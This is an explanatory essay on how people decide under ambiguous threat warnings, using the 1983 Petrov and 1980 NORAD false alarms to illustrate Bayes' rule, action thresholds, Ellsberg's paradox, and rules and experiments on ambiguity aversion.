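# How people decide under ambiguous threat information, and how AI-generated assessments change that judgement

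## What makes a threat warning ambiguous

A threat assessment is a statement, by a person or a machine, of whether a danger is real and how likely it is. Commanders, police officers and officials have to decide whether to act on such assessments or wait, often within minutes and often without a reliable estimate of the probability. Researchers distinguish *risk*, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as in roulette, from *ambiguity*, where they are unknown, imprecise or disputed. Most warnings of attack involve ambiguity, and this was already true when computers began to generate them during the Cold War.

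### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the command centre south of Moscow for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields for infrared light from rocket exhaust, and an algorithm assessed their data. That night the algorithm classed a signal as a missile launch. Within minutes it had counted five, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in a BBC interview, *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".

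Tensions at the time made an attack easier to believe. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. NATO was also preparing Able Archer 83, an exercise in the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders worried that it was cover for a real invasion (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*).

Petrov's crew also checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, which counted in favour of the alarm. But operators could look at the raw picture from the satellite's sensors, and they saw no launch in it. Radar operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles. If these were the ground-based radars, their report was weak evidence against an attack. Forden and colleagues explain that such radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact, whereas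 the satellites were meant to give 30 minutes' warning. The radars would therefore have detected nothing during the first half of a real attack, and Petrov made up his mind in less than five minutes.

Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a false alarm. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest reconstruction of his reasoning. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, however bad relations were, and he expected an American first strike to involve far more than a handful of missiles. The satellite system was also new, and its own operators doubted its reliability. Petrov told the BBC that he was also suspicious because the detection had passed all 28 or 29 levels of checks that the system required to confirm a target.

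Petrov was still not certain. In a 2004 interview that the Sun Journal carried, he said he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in 2013 he put the odds at 50-50. The people further up the chain of command received a firm report that there was no attack, with no sign of his doubt.

The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, the sun and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were almost in line at that hour, close to the autumn equinox, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors. Their reconstruction fits the reported finding of a Soviet commission that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

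Sources disagree on whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to the BBC, a report of an attack would have triggered a retaliation protocol. Podvig disagrees, and he has the better case. The alarm had probably gone up the whole chain of command automatically, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear detonations before ordering a launch, and there is no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act. On that reading, the danger was "somewhat exaggerated". However, hardly any Soviet documents on such incidents exist, and much of the story relies on interviews Petrov gave decades later.

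### Where the ambiguity comes from

Petrov could not have looked up the probability that the alarm meant a real attack, because nobody had the figures needed to calculate it. One of them is the *base rate*, or how often the threat is real before taking any warning into account. The United States had never launched missiles at the Soviet Union, so Petrov had no past attacks to count and had to reason from politics and strategy instead.

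American officers had more past warnings to judge by. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, reports that in 1979 and 1980 US command centres convened between 1,500 and 2,000 conference calls a year over possible missile launches. Fewer than 100 a year concerned anything that might threaten North America, and none was an attack. This record supports a very low base rate for an attack on an ordinary night. During a crisis, an officer has reason to think an attack is more likely than that, but the record doesn't show how much more likely.

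The sensor's error rate may be as hard to know as the base rate. The Soviet military had formally accepted the satellites only nine months before Petrov's alarm, and a fault caused by an alignment of sun, cloud and spacecraft takes some seasons of operation to discover. The error rate can remain unclear even after long service. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which combined the data from all the American warning sensors, told Senate investigators that its computers or communication equipment sent out a false piece of information "two or three times a year". Nobody had kept a record of these errors before June 1980, so the investigators could not check the number.

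Reports can also contradict each other. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200 eighteen seconds later. NORAD had no sign of a launch from any sensor. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command could see direct data from some of those sensors, which also showed no launch, but about two minutes after the first reading ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. Over the next quarter of an hour, displays at different command centres showed 2,020 missiles, then 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. A 47-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 into the messages. The officers gave a good deal of weight to a screen that their own sensor data contradicted. This is an early instance of what psychologists later called automation bias, which means relying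 on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

Unlike broken chips and sunlit clouds, an enemy can adapt to the way the defender reasons. Petrov inferred that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but that inference is less reliable if the attacker knows that Soviet officers think this way and sends five first. Deception can also make a malfunction harder to recognise. Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, the senators who investigated the 1980 alarms, worried that an adversary might feed stray data into the warning system to confuse its operators. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that operators who have learned to expect such a trick will find it harder to trust their own judgement. They may take a screen full of nonsense, which would normally suggest a fault, as a sign that an attack is beginning.

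### Four outcomes, and the trouble with "cautious"

Whatever the probability, a threat is either real or not, and in the simplest case a person can either act or wait. Acting is a correct action if the threat is real and a false alarm if it is not. Waiting is a miss if the threat is real and correct restraint if it is not. In everyday speech, a sensor gives a "false alarm" whether or not anybody acts on it, and the 1983 alarm was false only in that sense. In the study of decisions, the harmful event is the action that follows.

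Someone who fears a false alarm will call holding fire cautious, but someone who fears missing a real attack may strike first and sincerely call that caution. The word "safe" is ambiguous in a similar way. In the BBC's account of Petrov's night, "the safe thing to do" would have been to refer the alarm upward, which was safe for Petrov but perhaps not for anyone else. Precautions can also look like threats. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines so that the aircraft could escape if missiles were on the way, but a Soviet observer might have thought they were preparing to attack.

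The terms "forceful" and "restrained" avoid the problem because they describe what a person does, not why. A forceful choice is to strike, shoot, detain or remove someone, while a restrained one is to wait, withdraw or seek more information. Fear may lead to either choice, and either may be a mistake.

### The action threshold

How sure a person should be before acting depends on how bad each of the four outcomes is. For example, a commander guarding a base must decide whether to fire on an approaching vehicle that may be attacking. The losses below are in arbitrary units, and larger numbers are worse.

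| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Correct action: 50 | False alarm: 70 |
| **Wait** | Miss: 100 | Correct restraint: 0 |

Acting on a real threat still counts as a loss of 50, because people die in the fight and part of the attack may get through. A miss counts as a loss of 100. A false alarm counts as a loss of 70, because the commander has killed people who meant no harm and may have started a conflict.

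Call the probability of a real threat p. The expected loss of a choice is the loss in each state of the world, weighted by how likely that state is. For acting it is 50p + 70(1 − p), and for waiting it is 100p. Acting has the lower expected loss when

50p + 70(1 − p) < 100p

which simplifies to 70 < 120p, or p > 7/12. The *action threshold* is therefore about 58%.

In general, the threshold depends on two quantities. The first is the loss that acting avoids if the threat is real, here 100 − 50 = 50. The second is the extra loss that acting causes if the threat is not real, here 70 − 0 = 70. The threshold is the second quantity divided by the sum of the two, or 70/(70 + 50). The threshold rises if a false alarm would be worse and falls if a miss would be worse.

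Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a third option, ordering a test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and orders the test if it is in between, where the test is worth its risks. A commander's equivalent of a test is a second sensor, a patrol or a telephone call, which is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision.

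The threshold also separates what a person believes from what they should do. With these losses, a commander who puts the chance of an attack at 50% should still wait, because the threshold is 58%. Soviet nuclear strategy made the threshold much higher. Podvig describes forces that Soviet planners designed to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets. The less a commander loses by waiting, the higher the threshold. If the loss from a miss in the table falls from 100 to 60, the threshold rises to 70/80, or 87.5%. Petrov's 50-50 estimate was far too low to justify a launch by that standard.

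### What an alarm does to the probability

The commander now needs a value for p. Suppose that 1% of approaching vehicles are real threats, and that a sensor sounds for 90% of the real threats and 5% of the harmless vehicles. When it sounds, the commander needs to know the chance of a threat given an alarm. Many people would first guess about 90%, but that is the chance of an alarm given a threat.

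Counting makes the difference plain. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are threats and the sensor sounds for 90 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless and it sounds for 495 of those. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are real, and 90/585 is about 15%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(threat given alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.154

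The alarm has made a threat about fifteen times as likely as before, but a threat is still unlikely. At a 15% chance of a threat, the expected loss is about 67 for acting and 15 for waiting.

So far this is risk, because the commander knows every number. Now suppose intelligence officers can agree only that the base rate lies somewhere between 0.2% and 2%. Run through Bayes' rule, the lower figure gives about 3.5% after an alarm and the higher one about 27%. The commander no longer has a probability, only a range in which the top is nearly eight times the bottom. Yet the whole range lies below 58%, so anyone who compares expected losses will wait, whichever figure they believe. (Some formal decision rules for unknown probabilities do not compare expected losses at all, and they can recommend something else.)

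Ambiguity starts to affect the decision when the disputed range spans the threshold. This happens if a second sensor, with the same error rates but failing for unrelated reasons, also sounds an alarm. The 1% base rate then gives a probability of about 77%, which is above the threshold, and the disputed range becomes roughly 39% to 87%. Two officers who agree about the sensors and every loss in the table can then reasonably disagree about whether to fire.

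Later alarms add very little evidence to the first when a single fault can set off all of them. Petrov's screen showed five launches, but all five detections came from one satellite looking at one stretch of sunlit cloud.

The sensor's error rate can matter as much as the base rate. If the base rate stays at 1% but the sensor sounds for only 0.5% of harmless vehicles, the probability that a single alarm indicates a threat is about 65%. This lower error rate changes the right choice from waiting to acting, but for a new system the rate may not have been measured.

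The same arithmetic is relevant to a claim Vladimir Putin made at the Valdai forum in October 2026. According to Mamrov (2026), in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, a report for the Russian news site Vesti, he said that any algorithm would have treated Petrov's signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike. The 1983 algorithm did raise the alarm. But a program that combined the signal with a low base rate and a high rate of sensor error would have found an attack unlikely, much as Petrov did, although its designers would have had to guess both figures.

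## Decision rules for unknown probabilities

After two alarms, the commander in the vehicle example knows only that the chance of a real threat is between 39% and 87%, while the threshold for firing is 58%. Broadly, the commander can choose one number in the range, ignore probabilities altogether, or work with the whole range. Theorists have proposed rules of each kind since the 1940s, and a commander with the same facts might fire under one rule and hold fire under another.

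### Savage's single probability

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument for settling on one number in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage started from bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads treats rain as more likely than not, whether or not they have ever looked at a weather record. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of consistency conditions, or *axioms*, behaves as if they had a probability for every event and picked the option with the best expected result. In terms of losses, the rule is:

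choose the option a with the smallest Σ p(s) × L(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, L(a, s) is the loss from option a in that state, and p(s) is the person's own probability for that state, known as a *subjective prior*. The action threshold comes from this calculation.

Much of the proof depends on an axiom called the *sure-thing principle*. If two options have the same result in some state of the world, that result should make no difference to the choice between them. For example, if two convoy routes would be equally bad in snow, the choice between them shouldn't depend on how bad snow would be.

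### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described choices that many sensible people make but that no assignment of probabilities can explain.

The simpler of the two cases has two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn. But most would rather draw from Urn II, whether they have to bet on red or on black. These preferences imply that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in Urn I. That is impossible, because every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

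The other case tests the sure-thing principle directly. One urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very commonly prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Call the three probabilities r, b and y. The first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No probabilities satisfy both, whatever the size of the prize. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because drawing yellow gives the same payoff under both bets in each pair and so should not affect either choice.

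Ellsberg collected these answers informally from colleagues, so they show that some thoughtful people follow the pattern, but not how common it is. A minority preferred the unknown urn. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms or said they would. Others violated them and still wanted to after Ellsberg showed them the contradiction. Savage was among this last group when Ellsberg last asked him.

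Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider how good the outcomes are, how likely they seem, and how far they can trust the information behind those likelihoods. He called the information ambiguous when that trust is low. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the information conflicts, as it did for the American officers in June 1980.

### Rules that leave probability out

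Economists usually state decision rules in terms of utility, a measure of how good an outcome is. When outcomes are measured as losses, as in the vehicle example, maximums and minimums swap, so maximising the minimum utility becomes minimising the maximum loss.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 that people with no idea of the probabilities should look only at the worst that each option can bring. This is *minimax loss*:

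choose the option a with the smallest value of max L(a, s) over all states s

The worst result of firing at the vehicle is a false alarm, with a loss of 70, and the worst result of waiting is a miss, with a loss of 100, so under this rule the commander fires. The rule comes from the theory of zero-sum games, in which an opponent gains whatever you lose and so has reason to bring about your worst case. Most drivers on a road have no such aim. The rule also ignores probabilities, so the sensor's readings can't change the decision. The commander would fire on all 10,000 vehicles in the earlier example, including the 9,405 harmless ones that set off no alarm.

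Another fault of minimax loss is that unavoidable losses can change which option it favours. If the threat is real, the base loses at least 50 whatever the commander does. Subtracting that 50 from the losses for acting and waiting when the threat is real changes nothing the commander can influence. But the largest loss is then 70 for acting and 50 for waiting, so the rule favours waiting.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested giving some weight to the best case as well. If α is the weight on the worst case, the rule is:

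choose the option a with the smallest value of α × (largest loss) + (1 − α) × (smallest loss)

For the vehicle, this comes to 50 + 20α for acting and 100α for waiting, so the commander fires if α is above 0.625. The difficulty is that α describes only the commander's pessimism. Two officers with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 will disagree about firing on the same vehicle, and no intelligence report could resolve their disagreement.

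Savage, also in 1951, described *minimax regret*. Regret in this sense is arithmetic, not a feeling. It is the gap between the loss a person suffers and the smallest loss they could have had in the same state of the world:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − (smallest loss available in s)

choose the option a with the smallest value of max R(a, s) over all states s

| | Regret if threat is real | Regret if threat is not real | Largest regret |
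|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| **Wait** | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Under minimax regret, the commander waits. Regret is calculated by subtracting the lowest loss in each column from every loss in that column. This removes the unavoidable loss of 50, which is the only reason minimax regret and minimax loss lead to different decisions about the vehicle.

With only two options and two states, minimax regret always gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance that the threat is real, even though the rule is designed to avoid probabilities. The 50 and the 70 in the last column also set the action threshold, which is 58%. The commander waits because 50% is below that threshold.

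The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for decisions about medical treatment and public policy, arguing that it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one available. This is an advantage over minimax loss, under which a single very bad state can determine the choice even if the options lead to nearly the same outcome in that state.

The weakness of choosing by regret is that adding an option can reverse the choice between the existing ones. Suppose the commander could also shell the whole road, for a loss of 20 if the threat is real, because the shells would stop the attackers much further out, and 150 if it is not. The smallest possible loss from a real threat falls from 50 to 20, so the regret from waiting when the threat is real rises from 50 to 80. The largest regret from firing at the vehicle stays at 70. The commander rejects shelling the road, which has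 a largest regret of 150, but switches from waiting to firing at the vehicle. Ellsberg observed that people who choose by regret break Savage's requirement of a complete and consistent ranking of the options, and they do so through reversals like this one. Having the artillery available doesn't change what happens to the base, or to the people in the vehicle, if the commander fires at it or waits, though a defender of the rule might say that it makes a miss worse in hindsight, since the commander could have prevented more of the loss.

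None of these three rules can explain people's choices between the urn bets. Every bet on the three-colour urn has the same best result ($100), worst result (nothing) and largest regret, so a person who followed any of the rules would have no preference between the bets. The rules are meant for complete ignorance, but people facing this urn know that a third of the balls are red.

### Rules that work with a range

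Gilboa and Schmeidler, two economists, published the best-known rule for partial knowledge in 1989. Under *maxmin expected utility*, a person keeps a whole set of probabilities, C, that the evidence does not exclude. They work out the expected result of each option under every one and judge the option by the worst. For losses:

choose the option a with the smallest value of max Σ p(s) × L(a, s) over all p in C

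Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for his. They weakened one of the usual consistency conditions and added a new one, uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. In the two-urn problem, mixing the bets on red and black from Urn I removes the ambiguity, because a person who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the proportion of red balls in the urn.

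The rule fits the common answers to the three-colour urn. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3, so its worst case is 0. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while the probability of winning on "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

For the vehicle, the expected loss is 70 − 20p from firing and 100p from waiting. After a single alarm, with p between 3.5% and 27%, the worst expected loss is about 69 for firing and 27 for waiting, so the commander waits. After the second alarm, with p between 39% and 87%, the figures are about 62 and 87, so the commander fires. Unlike Wald's commander, this one responds to evidence, but also judges firing by the lowest probability of a threat and waiting by the highest, because those give the worst expected loss for each option.

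A weakness of maxmin is that the decision depends only on the ends of the range. Suppose that after the first alarm one analyst insists that the base rate could be 12%, while all the others put it between 0.2% and 2%. The top of the updated range rises from 27% to 71%, the worst expected loss from waiting rises to 71, and the commander fires. Once the set includes the 12%, it makes no difference how many analysts disagree with that estimate or how good their reasons are.

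Several rules soften this. One, usually called *alpha-maxmin*, applies Hurwicz's weights to the best and worst expected losses in the range. After one alarm the commander waits at any weight, because even the worst expected loss from waiting is lower than the best expected loss from firing. After two alarms the commander fires if the weight on the worst case is above about 35%. The weight still depends on temperament, but it affects the decision only when the evidence leaves it open.

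Ellsberg had proposed a rule in which a person combines a best estimate with the worst case:

value of an option = ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value in the range)

The weight ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. If winning the three-colour bet is worth 6, a bet on red is worth 2. Someone whose best guess is that there are 30 black balls also expects 2 from a bet on black, but the worst case for that bet is 0, so at a confidence of 1/4 they value it at only 0.5. If a sample from the urn raises their confidence to 3/4, they value it at 1.5. Ellsberg stressed that such a person acts as though the worst case were somewhat more likely than it seems, without actually expecting it.

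The *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses every probability in the range and not only the extremes. The person gives each candidate probability p a weight μ(p) and puts the expected loss through a curve φ that makes large expected losses count more than proportionally:

choose the option a with the smallest value of Σ μ(p) × φ(expected loss of a under p)

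Suppose that after two alarms a commander gives a weight of two thirds to the 39% estimate and one third to the 87% estimate. The average is 55%, which is below the threshold, so under Savage's rule the commander waits. Now let φ square each expected loss. The expected losses from acting are 62.2 and 52.6, and the weighted average of their squares is about 3,500. The expected losses from waiting are 39 and 87, and the weighted average of their squares is about 3,540. Acting has the lower average, so the commander fires. This method requires somebody to supply both the weights and the curve φ, and a person who cannot name a single probability for the threat may find it no easier to say how likely each estimate is to be right.

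In that example, aversion to ambiguity favours the forceful option. An ambiguity-averse person avoids the option whose expected loss depends most on the disputed probability p, which here is waiting. Each percentage point added to p raises the expected loss from waiting by 1 but lowers the expected loss from acting by only 0.2. Ellsberg expected his rule to favour the status quo in many cases, because people usually know more about the effects of carrying on as they are than about the effects of something new. That reasoning would favour restraint if the main unknown were the consequences of firing, perhaps because it might start a war.

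### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Economists have argued for decades over whether the people who kept to their urn choices were making a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make the sharpest attack in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published in final form a year later as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that the urn choices look reasonable only if nothing new happens between the decision and the result.

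Suppose someone prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" and will learn, before choosing, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red. The chance of red is then between 1/3 (if the other 60 balls are all black) and 1 (if none are), and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so someone who judges by the worst case drops the plan to bet on black.

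Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider three responses to this reversal and find all of them embarrassing. A person who doesn't foresee it can lose money for nothing. For example, they may be offered a free bet on "red or yellow", or the chance to pay a small fee and choose between red and black after hearing about yellow. They pay the fee, intending to bet on black, but then bet on red, which leaves them with the bet they could have had for free. A person who does foresee the reversal will turn down the information to stick to their plan. A person who adjusts their beliefs to fit the original plan will let money already spent affect their later choices. In one example, someone can pay to add a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. At a price of 3, they pay and, on learning that the ball is not yellow, bet on the colour with the unknown share. At any price above 3.33, they decline and later bet on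 the colour with the known share, although the remaining bet and the information about it are the same in both cases.

They also suggest that the urn choices come from a habit formed in ordinary life, where the person offering a bet may control the odds and it is sensible to be wary of odds you can't check. People carry that habit over to an urn that nobody is manipulating. This explanation weakens the case for ambiguity aversion less in war than in the laboratory, because an enemy often does control the odds.

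Marciano Siniscalchi's 2009 reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the calculations but doesn't find the results embarrassing. People can't have full freedom in their attitudes to ambiguity, stick to every plan they make, and also decide at each point by looking only at what can still happen. They must give up at least one of these, and Siniscalchi sees no principle of rationality that determines which. Turning down information also doesn't show a dislike of it. If people could commit to a plan in advance, extra information would never make them worse off and might help. They refuse it only because they can't commit, much as a smoker may throw away a packet of cigarettes. Siniscalchi does agree that it is irrational to reverse a plan without having foreseen the reversal.

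Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, answer the charge of irrationality differently, by arguing that satisfying the axioms can itself be irrational. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with each other, but don't require the beliefs behind them to fit the facts. A person could be certain that smoking is harmless and never break an axiom. One of their examples is an American administration deciding whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The experts disagree about how likely this is, and the right decision at 90% differs from the right decision at 20%. Gilboa and colleagues consider it irrational to pick 90% simply because the theory requires a number, and then go to war on that basis. They do not claim that maxmin is perfectly rational either, and think such a case may have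 no perfectly rational choice, only more and less rational ones.

*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, another reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, argues more narrowly that many of their criticisms do not apply to newer models of ambiguity, although they had claimed that the criticisms applied to all such models. It also argues that urns are a poor setting for seeing why reasonable people might care about ambiguity.

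Gilboa and colleagues are right that a made-up probability is a poor justification for killing people, and that following the axioms does not improve it. But threat warnings come in one after another, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's reversals occur in such sequences. A commander who judges every new report by its worst case may drop a sound plan halfway through, or avoid sending out a patrol for fear of what its report will lead them to do. Siniscalchi's answer works best when people can commit in advance, for example through rules of engagement written before anyone sees a vehicle.

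### Precaution when both choices are dangerous

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the precautionary principle, a form of the worst-case judgement that people often defend as prudence. In its strong form, the principle forbids any course that might do grave harm until somebody shows that it is safe. Sunstein objects that every option often carries grave risk, in which case the principle forbids them all, including doing nothing. For the commander, it rules out both firing and waiting. The principle seems to offer guidance only because people have one of the dangers in mind and overlook the rest.

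Gilboa and colleagues describe a similar problem in public health. An official has to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths itself. Nobody knows the exact probabilities, and with so many babies, some will probably die either way. The researchers describe two usual ways to make such a decision.

One way to avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes is to compare worst cases instead of forbidding them. For the commander, the "precaution" is then to open fire, because the worst case of firing (70) is smaller than the worst case of holding fire (100). Another way is to keep to a default unless there is good reason to leave it, as doctors keep to common practice. In the example of the suspected nuclear programme, the default is peace. A default prevents paralysis, but it creates a bias towards the status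 quo, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a good reason to abandon it.

Another answer, from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, is to limit precaution to certain conditions. Borrowing from John Rawls, Gardiner holds that choosing by the worst case makes sense when people have little reliable information about probabilities, when the other options could end in disaster, and when they care little about doing better than the minimum the careful option guarantees. The commander may well meet the first two conditions but clearly fails the third, because firing guarantees only that the loss will be no more than 70, and waiting avoids that loss if the vehicle is harmless.

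## How people respond to vague, disputed and numerical probabilities

Experiments find that people's attitudes to unknown probabilities change with the odds and with whether they stand to gain or lose, and that many people have no strong attitude. Most people show ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, when they bet on Ellsberg's urns, and many decision rules for unknown probabilities include it for that reason. But those bets offer a reasonably good chance of winning money, while a commander who may be under attack faces a possible loss that is often improbable.

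### Gains, losses and rare events

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, compared gains with losses and moderate probabilities with low ones in a single design. Each of their 501 participants first picked a colour, before hearing the rules, so that nobody could suspect the experimenters of rigging the bags against them. They then chose between two opaque bags of 100 coloured chips, one with a known mix of colours and the other with an unknown mix. Drawing a chip of their colour won them €20 in the gain conditions, and in the loss conditions it lost them the €20 they had received at the start. The chance of drawing their colour was 50% with two colours and 10% with ten.

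The participants then worked through a list of similar choices in which the known odds changed step by step. The point at which a person switched bags showed how strongly they preferred or avoided ambiguity. Between 63% and 78% of people in these four conditions switched where someone indifferent to ambiguity would, although some of them may have had a preference too weak for the list to detect.

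| Bet | Chose the unknown bag: everyone | Chose the unknown bag: people with a clear attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |

People with a clear attitude avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. Each condition had only 17 to 26 such people, but other research supports the pattern. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found it with bets on stock indices, where the uncertainty is real rather than created by an experimenter. *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* notes that only a minority of studies find ambiguity aversion for losses of moderate or high probability. Trautmann and van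 de Kuilen's review, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), reports mixed evidence on what moderates these attitudes and how well they predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

The unlikely loss is the bet most like a threat warning, but its results are the least clear. Most participants preferred the unknown bag, while most of those with a clear attitude avoided it. The full group's preference also faded when people worked through the list. Real decisions usually mix possible gains with possible losses. When Kocher and colleagues offered an even chance of winning or losing €10, only 34% chose the unknown bag, but that result also faded in the list.

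These attitudes may make waiting more attractive to the commander with two alarms and a range of 39% to 87%. The expected loss from waiting depends heavily on the disputed probability, and people tend to tolerate or even seek such ambiguity when a loss is likely. Under maxmin, the commander would fire instead. If an attack is improbable, people who dislike ambiguity about unlikely losses have a reason to act, much as they might buy insurance. However, these inferences extrapolate far from an experiment with €20 at stake, and in the vehicle example neither option has a known expected loss.

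In Ert and Trautmann's *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity* (2014), people sampled the outcomes of an ambiguous option before choosing, and the usual pattern reversed. An officer who has watched hundreds of warnings come to nothing may therefore respond differently from an official who reads about one. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, points out that in most urn experiments somebody else knows what the urn contains. When Chen removed this better-informed party but kept the ambiguity, people preferred the ambiguous bet. This supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that the urn choices come from a habitual wariness of the other party.

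### The pull toward even odds

Dislike of ambiguity is only one part of how people respond to it. They also tend to treat every uncertain event as closer to a 50% chance than they believe it to be, which researchers call *likelihood insensitivity*. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, describe it with a curve that converts the probability a person believes into the weight it has in their choices. The curve can differ between sources of uncertainty, so the same person may respond to a change in probability more for a domestic stock index than for a foreign one. It typically rises steeply near 0% and 100% and is too flat in between. A simple straight-line version, for a person who is insensitive but neither likes nor dislikes ambiguity, is:

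weight = (1 − a) × p + a/2, for any p between 0 and 1

Here a is the degree of insensitivity. At a = 0 the weight equals the probability, and at a = 1 every uncertain event has a weight of 50%.

Measuring a person's attitude to ambiguity is difficult because researchers can't see what the person believes. Someone who pays little for a bet on an event may dislike ambiguity or may think the event unlikely. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) found a way to separate these two explanations. They divide the future into three events, exactly one of which will happen. For example, an attack may come this week, come later or never come. For each event, and each pair of events such as "this week or later", they find what known chance of winning a prize a person considers as good as a bet on it.

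A person's three probabilities must add up to 100%. Whatever they are, they average 1/3 for single events and 2/3 for pairs, so the unknown beliefs cancel out. If s is the average answer for single events and c the average for pairs, the two indexes are:

ambiguity aversion = 1 − (c + s)

insensitivity = 3 × (1/3 − (c − s))

Aversion and insensitivity are both zero for someone who is neutral towards ambiguity. A person whose answers average 40% for single events and 60% for pairs has an aversion of zero and an insensitivity of 0.4, because going from one event to two moves their answers by 20 points instead of 33. Averages of 25% and 55% give an aversion of 0.2 and an insensitivity of 0.1. A later paper, *Belief hedges* (2021), extends the same cancelling method to other sets of events.

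Baillon and colleagues used the indexes to study time pressure and found that it did not make people more averse to ambiguity but did make them more insensitive. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* reports insensitivity in the general population too, where more insensitive people were less likely to own shares or a private business.

Insensitivity can give a rare threat much more weight in a decision than its probability. Suppose the commander has an insensitivity of 0.4. Before the sensor reports anything, an approaching vehicle has a 1% chance of being a threat, but that chance has a weight of about 21% in the commander's choice. One alarm raises the chance to 15% but the weight only to 29%. Because the weight rises by a much smaller proportion than the probability, Abdellaoui and colleagues expect new information to have little influence on insensitive people.

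With a threshold of 58%, the commander still makes the right choice. But suppose the base has an ammunition store, which raises the loss from a miss from 100 to 680 and lowers the threshold to 10%. The commander should wait when the chance of an attack is 1%, but they give that chance a weight of 21%, so they would fire on every vehicle before any alarm sounded. If the force can instead absorb an attack and retaliate later, the threshold is 87.5%. A 95% chance of a real attack should then be enough to act on, but its weight is only 77%, so the commander would wait. Insensitivity thus leads to false alarms when the threshold is low and to misses when it is high.

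### When sources disagree

Two analysts might both tell the commander that the chance of an attack is between 39% and 87%, or one might say 39% and the other 87%. People respond differently to these two cases, even though they are identical under maxmin.

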